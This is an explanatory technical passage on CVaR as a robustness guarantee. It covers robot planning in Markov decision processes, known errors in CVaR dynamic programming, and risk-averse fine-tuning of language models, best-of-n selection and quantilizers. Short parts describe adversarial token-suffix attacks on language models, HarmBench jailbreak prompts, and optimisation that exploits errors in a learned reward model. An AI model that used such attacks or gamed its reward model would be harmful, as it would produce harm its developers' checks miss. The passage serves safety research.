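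To cover that group, about 0.9% of the images, α must be 0.009 or less. Both ceilings are then 100%. Log loss would not give a tighter limit on errors, because each error has a log loss of at least 0.69 and the worst 0.9% of images are all errors for both classifiers. CVaR training did help the worst group here, but only the test on labelled members of that group shows this.

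## Applying CVaR to sequential decisions

A robot's turn at one junction determines which junctions it meets later, unlike a classifier's answer, which does not affect the next input. Sequential decisions like the robot's are usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the system is in some state, chooses an action, incurs a cost and moves to the next state. The probabilities of the possible next states, called transition probabilities, depend only on the current state and action. The sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory.

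Under a fixed policy, a trajectory's probability under P is the product of its transition probabilities. We can therefore treat each trajectory as a single outcome with total cost C. Static CVaR is the CVaR of this total, so the ratio cap means that no trajectory can become more than 1/α times as likely as under P. An engineer may find this condition hard to judge, because knowledge about an environment usually concerns single events, such as how often a wheel skids, rather than whole trajectories.

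### A budget shared across the run

Chow and colleagues restate the condition in terms of single transitions. They imagine an adversary who multiplies the probability of moving from state x_{t−1} to state x_t at step t by a factor δ_t(x_t | x_{t−1}). The altered probabilities out of each state must still add up to 1, and along every trajectory the factors must satisfy

δ_1(x_1 | x_0) × δ_2(x_2 | x_1) × … × δ_T(x_T | x_{T−1}) ≤ 1/α

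Their claim is that the highest expected total cost this adversary can cause equals static CVaR at α.

The adversary's reweighting factors across all the steps of a run can multiply to at most 1/α. Suppose the delivery robot collides only if it meets a wet patch and then skids. At α = 0.05, the adversary can make wet patches four times as likely and skids five times as likely, but it can't make both 20 times as likely. A factor below 1 at one step allows larger factors at later steps of the same run.

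This gives a way to choose α. If a shift multiplies no transition probability by more than u, and at most n of the transitions it makes likelier can occur in one run, then CVaR at level α = 1/uⁿ covers the shift. For example, if four transitions in a run double in probability, the trajectory becomes at most 16 times as likely, which is within the cap of 20 at α = 0.05. If a transition can become likelier at every step of a 100-step run, the same cap allows an increase of only about 3% per step, since 1.03¹⁰⁰ is about 19.

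A small change at every step can therefore exceed the limit on reweighting over a long run. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of skidding at each of 1,000 steps, and a new floor raises this to 2%. Every trajectory with 19 or more skids becomes more than 20 times as likely, and about 62% of runs on the new floor have that many. At α = 0.05, the uncertainty set allows a trajectory to become at most 20 times as likely, so this shift is far outside the set even though no transition probability has more than doubled.

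The claim also requires a deterministic policy. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that with a random policy, reweighting trajectories changes the probabilities of actions as well as transitions. If a robot tosses a fair coin to choose between a route that always costs 0 and one that always costs 100, its CVaR at α = 0.5 is 100, but no change in the transition probabilities can raise its expected cost above 50 while the coin stays fair. CVaR is still a valid upper bound on the robot's expected cost, but it allows for a change in the robot's own behaviour that may be impossible.

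### Why the adversary needs a memory

The equality is not quite right even for a deterministic policy. In their proof, Chow and colleagues multiply the adversary's factors together to get one weight for each trajectory, then replace the maximum over these products with a maximum over all trajectory weights that lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1. But some of those trajectory weights are not products of the adversary's factors, because each factor depends only on the step number and two successive states.

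Three fair coins, tossed one after another, show the difference. The state is the face of the latest coin, the cost is the number of heads, and α = 1/2. Three heads have probability 1/8 and exactly two heads have probability 3/8, so together they form the worst half of outcomes. CVaR is (3 × 1/8 + 2 × 3/8)/0.5 = 2.25. The only allowed reweighting with this expected cost doubles the probability of each of the four sequences with at least two heads and gives the other four probability zero.

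| First two coins | Factor used so far | Factor left | Probability that the third coin is heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Heads, tails | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tails, heads | 1 | 2 | 1 |

After two heads the budget is used up, so the third coin stays fair. After tails and then heads, the whole budget is left, and the third coin must land heads. The latest coin shows heads in both cases, so an adversary who sees only that coin has to treat them alike and cannot produce this reweighting. The most it can achieve is 2.125, for example by following the same plan but leaving the third coin fair whenever the second is heads.

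The equality does hold for an adversary who remembers the history. Under any distribution over trajectories, the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of each next state given everything that came before. Grand-Clément uses this fact to state the equivalence with transition probabilities that may depend on all earlier states, which closes the gap in the proof.

The adversary can choose the worst weights knowing only the step number, the current state and the cost so far, because those weights can depend on total cost alone. In the coin example, the number of heads so far distinguishes the two cases. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) describes an adversary whose remaining budget is part of the state, and that budget also distinguishes the two cases.

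The error does not invalidate a safety claim. Every change that an adversary without memory can make is still a reweighting of trajectories within the cap, so CVaR remains an upper bound on the expected cost. This bound can be higher than necessary, though, because many real changes do not depend on what happened earlier in a run. For example, a new floor is equally slippery however often the robot has already skidded. If all three coins have the same altered bias, the probability of heads on each can be at most 0.63, because the probability of three heads cannot exceed 1/4. The expected number of heads is then at most 1.89.

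### A budget renewed at every step

*Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) analyses a stronger adversary, who can multiply transition probabilities by up to 1/α at every step, whatever happened before. At α = 1/2, this adversary can make a fair coin land heads every time. Three heads in a row then becomes eight times as likely, and over T steps the factor can reach (1/α)^T.

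| What can change in the coin example | Highest expected number of heads |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 |
| One bias common to all coins, shared budget of 2 | 1.89 |
| Each coin's bias, given the latest coin, shared budget of 2 | 2.125 |
| Each coin's bias, given all earlier coins, shared budget of 2 | 2.25 (static CVaR) |
| Each coin's bias, budget of 2 for every coin | 3 |

Osogami proves that planning against the stronger adversary is equivalent to minimising an iterated CVaR. To compute it for a given policy, we start at the last step and find the CVaR of the remaining cost from each possible state. We then treat these values as costs, take their CVaR one step earlier, and continue back to the start. Rigter (2022) warns in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that iterated CVaR compounds the risk of a poor outcome at every step, so it can be much more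 cautious than static CVaR and is harder to interpret.

Iterated CVaR also depends on when information arrives. Tossing the three coins together, as one step, lowers iterated CVaR from 3 to 2.25 without changing the distribution of the number of heads. Making a robot's controller act twice as often could therefore change its iterated CVaR even if the distribution of total cost stayed the same.

Grand-Clément describes this dependence on timing as one of the main problems with step-by-step risk measures. Under fairly general conditions, the mean and the essential maximum of the total cost are the only coherent risk measures that can be computed step by step and still depend only on the total's distribution. Anyone who wants a level of caution between these two has to give up one of these properties.

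Whether a per-step or a shared budget is better depends on the shift. A budget of 2 at every step covers the new floor that doubles the chance of skidding, however long the run. It also covers environments where every uncertain transition takes its worst possible value in the same run, which is seldom plausible. The shared budget suits changes that affect a few moments of a run, such as a door that is more often closed.

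### Moved obstacles in a grid world

Neither adversary can give positive probability to a transition that has zero probability under P. Chow and colleagues' adversary also cannot change the cost of each action in each state. Osogami's adversary can change the distribution of costs, but only by reweighting costs that were already possible.

Chow and colleagues' test of robustness goes beyond these limits. A simulated robot crosses a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move costs 1, and a collision costs 40 and ends the run. Each move has a 5% chance of taking the robot to a random neighbouring cell. Costs are discounted by 5% per step.

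Two policies were computed on the original map, one that minimises expected cost and one that aims to minimise CVaR at α = 0.11. Twenty altered maps were made by moving each obstacle, with probability one half, to a neighbouring cell. Each policy ran 20 times on each altered map, without retraining.

| | Minimum expected cost | CVaR at α = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs out of 400 | Over 120 | 5 |
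| Average cost of successful runs | 18.1 | 18.9 |

The rise in average cost looks small partly because of discounting. With a discount of 5% per step, a total of 18.9 corresponds to a route about a fifth longer than a total of 18.1. Even so, most designers would accept that to reduce failures from about 30% to about 1%.

The equivalence does not explain this improvement. When an obstacle moves into a free cell, entering that cell leads to a collision, which had probability zero on the original map. As in the earlier example of the corridor with a new doorway, the upper bound on total cost could still hold if collisions overall became at most about nine times as likely, but the theorem does not limit how common they become when obstacles move.

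A more likely explanation is that the cautious policy keeps further away from obstacles. Moves sometimes go astray, so passing right beside an obstacle is risky even on the original map, and the policy leaves a margin to avoid this risk. Moving the obstacles by one cell cannot block a route that keeps at least one free cell between itself and every obstacle, but it can block a route that runs right beside one. If an obstacle is equally likely to move in each of four directions, it lands on the neighbouring cell of the route with probability 1/8, so a route that passes three obstacles this closely would be blocked on about a third of the maps. This is consistent with the failure count, since a route blocked on six of the 20 maps would fail 120 times.

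If this explanation is right, the benefit depends on the kind of change. The margin would not help if a new obstacle appeared in the middle of the cautious route. A simpler planner that treats every cell next to an obstacle as occupied might have done equally well, but the experiment compares the cautious policy only with the one that ignores risk. The 400 runs also use only 20 different arrangements of obstacles, so they provide less evidence than runs on 400 different arrangements would.

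### Splitting the risk level across steps

Simulated runs are enough to estimate the CVaR of a given policy, but finding the policy with the lowest CVaR is harder. To minimise mean cost, planners use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the run and chooses, in each state, the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and expected later cost. This works because the best action doesn't depend on how the system reached the state. For static CVaR, the best action can also depend on the cost so far, which affects whether the run ends up in the tail.

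Chow and colleagues' solution is to keep track of a risk level y, which starts at α. Whenever the adversary multiplies a transition probability by a factor ξ, the level becomes yξ, and the factor left for the rest of the run is 1 divided by the new level. For a fixed policy, they take the following decomposition from earlier work by Pflug and Pichler:

CVaR at level y = the maximum over ξ of Σ p(x′) ξ(x′) × (CVaR at level yξ(x′), given next state x′)

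Here p(x′) is the probability of moving to x′. The factors ξ(x′) lie between 0 and 1/y, and the altered probabilities p(x′)ξ(x′) add up to 1. In the coin example, the worst factors for the first coin are 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, so the levels become 0.75 and 0.25. At these levels, the CVaR of the total number of heads is 2.33 after heads and 2 after tails. The formula gives 0.5 × 1.5 × 2.33 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.25, which is the correct value.

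To find a good policy, Chow and colleagues put the choice of action inside this recursion, so that their planner picks the action with the lowest value at every state and level. They claimed that this finds the best policy for every α at once, provided the grid of levels is fine enough.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, disproved the claim with a one-step example. The version below converts their rewards to costs and adds 100 to each so that none is negative. The delivery robot starts at one of two entrances, each with probability 0.5, and has a choice only at the busy one.

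| Entrance | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | Shortcut | 150 with probability 0.4, otherwise 0 |
| Busy | Detour | 100 |
| Quiet | Only route | 90 |

When α = 0.5 and the robot uses the detour, the worst half of runs are those that start at the busy entrance, and CVaR is 100. If it uses the shortcut, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that cost 150 and another 30% that cost 90, so CVaR is (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90)/0.5 = 114. Choosing between the two at random does not lower CVaR below 100, so 100 is the lowest possible value, but the dynamic program returns 96. In the original units, the best possible CVaR of the reward is 0, and the program returns 4.

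The program goes wrong because it lets the planner choose an action after the adversary has divided up its budget. In this example, the risk level at the busy entrance equals the probability that the adversary gives to that entrance:

- **Probability 1:** the level is 1, so only the mean counts. The shortcut has a mean of 60, and the planner chooses it.
- **Probability 0.4 or less:** the shortcut counts as 150, and the planner chooses the detour.
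- **Probability 0.6:** both actions count as 100, and the expected total is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 90 = 96. The adversary cannot do better than this.

A real robot cannot adjust its action to the budget of an imaginary adversary. It has to choose a policy for the busy entrance first, and the adversary can then choose the worst distribution for that policy. The recursion swaps the order of the minimum over policies and the maximum over reweightings, which can lower the result but never raise it.

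Godbout and Durand trace the failure to inconsistent risk levels. Suppose the program's policy takes the detour at levels up to 0.6 and the shortcut above that. The robot reaches the busy entrance at level 0.6 and takes the detour. The worst reweighting for the detour makes the busy entrance certain, which corresponds to level 1. But at level 1 the policy takes the shortcut, so the recursion never evaluates the detour in its own worst case. Godbout and Durand prove that the program's figure for a policy is correct exactly when some assignment of levels fits both the worst reweighting and the policy's actions.

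Godbout and Durand also prove that, in terms of costs, the program's figure is never higher than the policy's true CVaR. So the planner can report a figure that is too low, and that figure is unsafe to use as a guarantee. The missing memory in the equivalence, by contrast, left CVaR valid as an upper bound. Users of such a planner should run the finished policy and calculate CVaR from its total costs, with the allowance for sampling error described earlier. The failure counts in the grid-world test are reliable because they come from simulated runs, but the cautious policy may not have had the lowest possible CVaR.

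The mistake can also lead to a worse decision. Godbout and Durand analyse a version of the counterexample with three actions. At α = 0.5, the program chooses one action although another has a lower CVaR. The best action is different for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the level is 0.5 in each case when the system has to choose, so no policy that depends only on the state and the level can be best for all three. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each value of α that matters.

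Several later planners relied on the original claim, and Hau and colleagues mention motion planning for automated vehicles as an affected application. Rigter and colleagues use the same recursion to solve a different problem, which arises in runs that go well. In their example, α is 0.1 and there is a 10% chance of reaching a bad state. The worst reweighting makes that state certain, so the other 90% of runs have level 0. In those runs the adversary's remaining budget is unlimited, so the planner minimises the highest possible cost for the rest of the run, even when taking more risk would not affect CVaR.

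Their remedy is to choose the policy with the lowest mean cost among those with the lowest CVaR. This reduced mean cost without changing CVaR in four simulated problems, including road navigation with real traffic data. However, the recursion can miss the best policy, so the CVaR that the remedy preserves may not be the lowest possible.

### Planning methods that remain valid

Hau and colleagues point out that their result doesn't affect planners that add the cost so far to the state. These planners use the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, under which the lowest possible CVaR is

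the minimum over w and over policies of w + E_P[(C − w)+]/α

For a fixed w, the planner minimises the mean of (C − w)+. Ordinary dynamic programming can do this if the state includes the cost so far, because the excess over w depends only on the final total. The planner then repeats the calculation for other values of w and keeps the best result, which works because the minimisations over policies and over w can be done in either order.

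| w | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 114 |
| 100 | 100 | 120 |

These figures are the formula's values for the robot with two entrances at α = 0.5. The lowest value over all w is 100 for the detour and 114 for the shortcut, so the method correctly chooses the detour. Its main drawback is computational, because the cost so far can take very many values and, unlike a risk level, has no natural upper limit. The method also has to be repeated for each α. This once seemed a disadvantage compared with Chow and colleagues' program, which gives a single policy for all α, but Godbout and Durand's result shows that such a policy cannot be optimal in general.

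A policy that minimises static CVaR at the start of a run may no longer look best when CVaR is recalculated partway through. At α = 0.65, the best plan before the start is to take the detour at the busy entrance, with a CVaR of 97.7 compared with 108.5 for the shortcut. Recalculating with the same α once the robot is at the busy entrance favours the shortcut, with 92.3 compared with 100 for the detour. The two calculations differ because the tail in the first includes runs from the quiet entrance. The ceiling of 97.7 applies only if the robot keeps to its original plan.

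Iterated CVaR avoids this conflict because the plan made at the start is still the best one at every later step. Ordinary dynamic programming can find this plan without including the cost so far in the state. However, the budget renews at every step, which adds caution and makes the result depend on timing.

Hau and colleagues prove that splitting the risk level does work for VaR. In terms of costs, VaR is a minimum over ways of dividing the level among the next states. A planner also minimizes over policies, so it can do the two minimizations in either order. But VaR has no uncertainty set, so the resulting policy has no guarantee on the mean cost after a shift.

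For problems too large for dynamic programming, designers can adjust the policy directly. They simulate a batch of runs, estimate how small changes to the policy's parameters would affect CVaR, and move the parameters a step in the direction that lowers it. Rigter notes in a survey that such methods find only a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve. A better policy may exist, but that doesn't invalidate a ceiling calculated from fresh runs of the finished policy.

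## Using CVaR in the fine-tuning of language models

Developers also adjust a language model step by step, using batches of its own responses. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model first learns to imitate good example responses, which produces the reference model. People then compare pairs of responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning increases the language model's mean predicted reward minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from the reference model.

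Safe RLHF adds a cost model trained on people's judgements of which response is more harmful, and limits the mean predicted cost. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a limit on the mean gives no guarantee about rare, severe harms. A limit on CVaR addresses this, but which distribution shifts it covers depends on what the calculation reweights.

### Prompts, responses or both

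An outcome here is a prompt together with the model's response. Suppose a harmful response costs 100 and any other response costs 0. Questions about medicines make up 2% of prompts, and 30% of the responses to them are harmful, compared with 0.1% of the responses to all other prompts. The mean cost is then about 0.7. At α = 0.02, CVaR can mean three different things.

| What can become up to 50 times as likely | Calculation | Ceiling on expected cost |
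|---|---|---|
| Any pair of prompt and response | CVaR over all pairs | 34.9 |
| Any prompt | CVaR of each prompt's average cost | 30 |
| Any response to a given prompt | Mean over prompts of each prompt's CVaR | 6.9 |

If every user asked about medicines, the expected cost would be 30, so the ceiling of 6.9 does not cover changes in prompts. But reweighting responses can also give the higher ceiling. If every prompt had the same 0.7% chance of a harmful response, reweighting prompts would leave the expected cost at 0.7, while reweighting responses would raise it to 34.9. Reweighting pairs always gives a ceiling at least as high as the other two, because it allows every change that either of them allows.

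For a finished model used by new people, the ceiling for prompts is the most relevant. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes writing a response as a Markov decision process in which each action adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the text. The next state is always the old text plus the chosen token, so a change in the environment can affect only the prompt. The ceiling for pairs is still valid, but it also covers cases where the model gives worse answers to the same prompts, which can't happen while its parameters and sampling settings stay fixed. An assistant that searches the web or runs programs is different, because the results it gets back can also change.

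To estimate the ceiling for prompts rather than for pairs, an evaluator needs several responses to each prompt.

### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary and colleagues sample a batch of prompts at each training step, generate one response to each, and update the model using only the responses with the lowest reward. Training starts with the whole batch and gradually narrows to the worst fraction α, so that the model also learns from good responses early on. The method ranks responses to different prompts against each other, so it reweights prompt-response pairs.

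The main tests of risk-averse training used GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. In one task, the model received the beginning of a film review and had to complete it in a positive tone. On the most negative beginnings, the average negativity of the completions was 1.16 after ordinary RLHF and 0.44 after risk-averse training. The standard deviations across three training runs of each method were 0.37 and 0.51, so this result is only suggestive. In two tasks about toxic text, the toxicity score was 0.36 and 0.27 lower than with ordinary RLHF, and the runs varied much less.

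These tests cover a shift towards difficult prompts, but the difficult prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The researchers also selected them by their tone, not by the cost of the response, so the scores are averages over a group of prompts, not CVaR.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes α as an input, so users can choose how cautious it should be. For each training prompt, they draw a value of α, sample several responses, and apply the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, using a small network to predict the threshold w for that prompt and α. This reweights the responses within each prompt but leaves the mix of prompts unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe Chaudhary and colleagues' method as also reweighting responses within each prompt, but that method generates only one response per prompt,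 so it has no tail within a prompt to select from.

The table shows results for a model with 70 million parameters on a dataset of harmful requests. Lower costs are better, and this cost model can output negative costs. The adjustable model had not trained at either of these values of α.

| Model | CVaR at α = 0.2 | CVaR at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| Risk-averse training at α = 0.9 only | −5.57 | −8.74 |
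| Risk-averse training at α = 0.1 only | −8.48 | −9.14 |
| Separate risk-averse model for each α | −8.58 | −9.21 |
| One model with adjustable α | −8.54 | −9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the separate ones and adds only about 1% to the number of parameters. But the model trained only at α = 0.1 also does almost as well at α = 0.8, so an adjustable α brings little benefit on this task. It may matter more for film reviews, where the average probability of a negative tone in the worst 80% of completions was 21% for the model trained at α = 0.1 and 9% for the one trained at α = 0.8. However, the results varied between runs by more than this difference.

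In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues test values of α not used in training, but not prompts from other sources. They treat α as a preference between safety and usefulness, and say that how to choose it for a real deployment is still unsolved. A user who sets α to 0.1 because medical questions might become ten times as common would misunderstand α, which covers only changes in the responses.

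Both methods also apply CVaR to the reward after subtracting the KL penalty. Even a harmless response can therefore fall in the tail if the new model is much more likely to give it than the reference model is.

### Comparing every quantile of cost

Chittepu and colleagues compare the new model's whole cost distribution with the reference model's. If the new model's cost is no higher at any quantile, which is called first-order stochastic dominance, then its mean cost, its CVaR at every α and every other spectral risk measure are also no higher.

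Full dominance is hard to enforce, so their training uses a weaker constraint. At each quantile where the new model has a lower cost, they record the improvement. A weighted average of these improvements must reach a chosen minimum. For CVaR, all the weight goes to the worst fraction α. The constraint ignores quantiles where the new model is worse, so what it guarantees is

new CVaR ≤ reference CVaR − required improvement + average worsening

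where the last term uses the same weights. Suppose every response from the reference model costs 10, while the new model's responses cost 0 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the other 1%. In the worst 5%, four-fifths of the quantiles improve by 10 and one-fifth worsen by 990. The average improvement is 8, so the new model meets a requirement of 8, although its CVaR has risen from 10 to 200. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the worsening being zero, and they report that it typically approaches zero as training converges. A developer can check this by calculating the finished model's CVaR directly.

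They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model and used the cost model to score its responses to test prompts. The cost model rated 97% of responses from the CVaR-weighted version as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. The CVaR-weighted version also had a lower CVaR than Safe RLHF, but a higher mean cost.

They then tested shifted prompts from HarmBench, a collection of requests designed to provoke harmful responses. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two responses was less harmful.

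| Weighting of quantiles | Wins against Safe RLHF | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| CVaR | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Rising steadily towards the worst (power) | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |

The CVaR version won slightly more often than it lost, but the standard deviations of its wins and losses across three runs were 7.8 and 6.6 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. The result for the power weighting is clearer, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.7 points. Together, the results are some evidence that extra weight on the tail helps with hostile prompts, but not that CVaR is the best choice of weights. The win count also doesn't measure how harmful each response is, so a model could win most comparisons and still have the worse tail.

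### Finding rare bad responses

Training on the tail becomes inefficient as the model improves. At α = 0.01, a method that keeps only the worst responses discards 99% of those it generates. Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF has a related problem, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces one.

To remedy this, they train a second language model to produce low-reward responses that the main model might still give, and then lower the main model's probability of giving them. The method has a similar aim to minimising CVaR, though it doesn't minimise CVaR itself. With models of up to about one billion parameters, it achieved a better balance than standard methods between average reward and the frequency of bad responses to new prompts from the same sources.

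Zhao and colleagues also tested attacks. For each of ten prompts, an automated search looked for ten extra tokens that would make the model misbehave, and an attack counted as successful if any of 1,000 responses was bad. Attacks appeared to succeed less often than they did against models trained in the standard way. These attacks are a more severe shift than a change in the mix of ordinary prompts, but ten prompts are too few to measure the benefit precisely.

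### Prompts with extremely low probability

A language model gives every token a positive probability at each step, unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely ones. It therefore gives every possible response a positive probability, and a similar model of users' prompts would do the same for prompts. In this formal sense, no prompt or response lies outside the support of P.

In practice, this helps little. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible strings of ten tokens. Even if every test prompt ended in ten random tokens, any particular ending would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷. An attacker who puts that ending on 0.1% of deployment prompts makes it 10⁴⁴ times as likely, and no usable α allows a ratio that large.

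The ceiling can still hold if the responses to these unusual prompts are harmless. But suppose one response in ten million is harmful in testing, and an attack raises this to one in 100. Harmful responses are then 100,000 times as likely, which requires α = 0.00001. At that level, certifying even a 10% ceiling on the failure rate takes three million tests without a failure. An evaluator who can estimate what share of prompts will be attacks can instead multiply that share by the maximum cost and add the result to the ceiling, as in the excess-mass bound.

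Ordinary prompts cause a milder form of the problem. Two users rarely type the same long question, so a test set contains almost none of the exact prompts that users will send after deployment. A usable claim has to be about kinds of prompt, such as questions about medicines, and assume that new prompts of each kind have the same average cost as the tested ones.

### Errors in the learned cost

All the training methods above use predicted rewards or costs. If the cost model rates a harmful response as harmless, reweighting can't correct the error, because it changes only the probabilities of outcomes and not the costs assigned to them. CVaR of the predicted cost therefore does not bound the true harm, even if deployment matches testing exactly.

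To get a valid bound, let the shortfall be the amount by which the true cost exceeds the predicted cost, or zero if it does not. The true cost is at most the predicted cost plus the shortfall, and CVaR is subadditive, so

CVaR of true cost ≤ CVaR of predicted cost + (mean shortfall)/α

Suppose 0.1% of responses are harmful, each at a cost of 100, and the cost model rates every response as 0. The model underestimates the mean cost by only 0.1, but at α = 0.01 the true CVaR is 10, while the predicted CVaR is 0. Training with a smaller α would not help, because these responses never enter the predicted tail.

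Learning costs from comparisons causes another difficulty, because the usual method fits only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 50 to the predicted cost of every response to one prompt would fit the comparisons equally well, but those responses could then fill the tail that CVaR averages. CVaR over all prompt-response pairs is meaningful only if something else, such as absolute ratings of harm, puts the costs for different prompts on the same scale.

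Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, show how to limit the CVaR of human ratings while using a machine score to filter responses:

1. Generate several responses to each of a set of calibration prompts, and ask people to rate the harm in every response.
2. For each possible threshold on the machine score, keep the responses that score below it and record the worst human rating among them. If none remain, the system declines to answer, at a cost of 0.
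3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of these worst ratings.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which this bound, and the bound at every lower threshold, is within the limit.

The guarantee holds for large samples however inaccurate the machine score is, although a poor score can force the system to decline more often. Chen and colleagues assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. But they limit CVaR over prompts and responses together, so the worst-case identity extends the result to other mixes of prompts. If the CVaR of human ratings is within the limit at α, the mean human rating is also within it for any mix of prompts that meets the ratio cap. The extension still assumes that the filter stays the same and that people recognise the harm when they rate it.

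### Choosing the best of n responses

Optimisation is itself a distribution shift, because it changes how often the model gives each response. A simple case is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. It can return a particular response only if at least one of the n samples is that response. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most n times the response's original probability. The density ratio is therefore at most n, and

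expected true cost of best-of-n ≤ CVaR of true cost at α = 1/n under the original model

This bound doesn't depend on the reward model, so it holds even if the reward model scores harmful responses highest. In the medicine example, selecting the best of 50 responses corresponds to α = 0.02 with the mix of prompts fixed, so the expected cost is at most 6.9. A selector that returned a harmful response whenever the 50 included one would have an expected cost of about 6.8. Best-of-50 could therefore raise the expected cost almost tenfold from 0.7, although a good reward model would lower it.

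Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how errors in the reward model grow when responses are selected for high reward. They measure these errors by their root mean square under the original model, ε. They measure how far a new distribution moves from the original by its coverage, which is the ratio of the new density to the original, averaged over the new distribution. The average error under the new distribution is at most ε times the square root of the coverage. For best-of-n with no tied rewards, the coverage is n²/(2n − 1), or about 25 when n is 50, so the average error can grow to about five times ε.

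Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid this growth in general. For any selection method and any achievable coverage number K of at least 16, they construct a case where some policy with coverage at most K has a true reward at least ε√K/4 higher than the method's. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the predicted reward stayed high. The accuracy of their proposed alternative, which penalises high density ratios, did not fall as n grew.

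*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an older proposal, Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, which limit the density ratio directly. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted base distribution by predicted utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might consist of actions a person would be likely to take. Each action in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, so a 0.1-quantilizer has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, provided costs can't be negative.

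CVaR at α = q gives a bound at least as tight. A quantilizer reaches the CVaR bound if its utility function ranks the highest-cost outcomes highest. It gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows. The same greedy procedure produces the worst-case reweighting, with cost in place of utility. For the same reason, no other method with this cap achieves a higher expected utility.

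The bound is useful only if the base distribution has a low true cost. The forum post *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that people may forget some failures when they write a reward function, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

A discussion of the post *Explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-n as simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good. With a cap of 10, a quantilizer's choices average the 95th percentile of predicted utility, while those of best-of-10 average about the 91st. Best-of-n needs 19 samples, and therefore a cap of 19, to average the 95th.

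### Training and repeated updates

KL-regularised training, the final stage of RLHF, doesn't automatically cap the density ratio. The model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each response its reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the rewards for a prompt lie within a range of width R, the density ratio is at most e^(R/β), which is about 20 when R is 3β and about 22,000 when R is 10β. If rewards have no upper limit, the ratio may have no cap.

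These caps apply to the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. A low average KL divergence does not provide a cap, just as a KL ball does not. Small changes to single tokens multiply over a response, as small changes to single steps do over a robot's run. If each of 100 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the whole response becomes about 13,800 times as likely.

Developers can measure this shift, however, because they can compute any response's probability under both models. They can sample responses from the new model, find each one's density ratio ξ, and average 1 − 1/(αξ) over the samples, counting 0 when ξ is at most 1/α. This average estimates the update's excess mass. Excess mass is much harder to estimate for a shift in users' prompts.

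When a developer updates a model repeatedly, the caps on how much each update can raise a response's probability multiply. If each of ten updates makes any response at most 1.5 times as likely, the ten together make it at most 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely. A bound calculated from the original model then needs an α of about 1/58, or 1.7%. MIRI notes that quantilizers likewise behave poorly in repeated games.

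The guarantee from a CVaR limit also weakens with each update. Suppose tests show that the average cost of a model's worst 5% of responses is within a limit. After one update with a cap of 1.5, the composition rule guarantees that limit only for the average of the worst 7.5%. After seven updates, it guarantees the limit only for the average of the worst 85%, and after eight, it no longer guarantees it even for the mean over all responses. Developers therefore need to test the model again after an update, using new responses and a measure of harm that does not rely on the cost model used in training.
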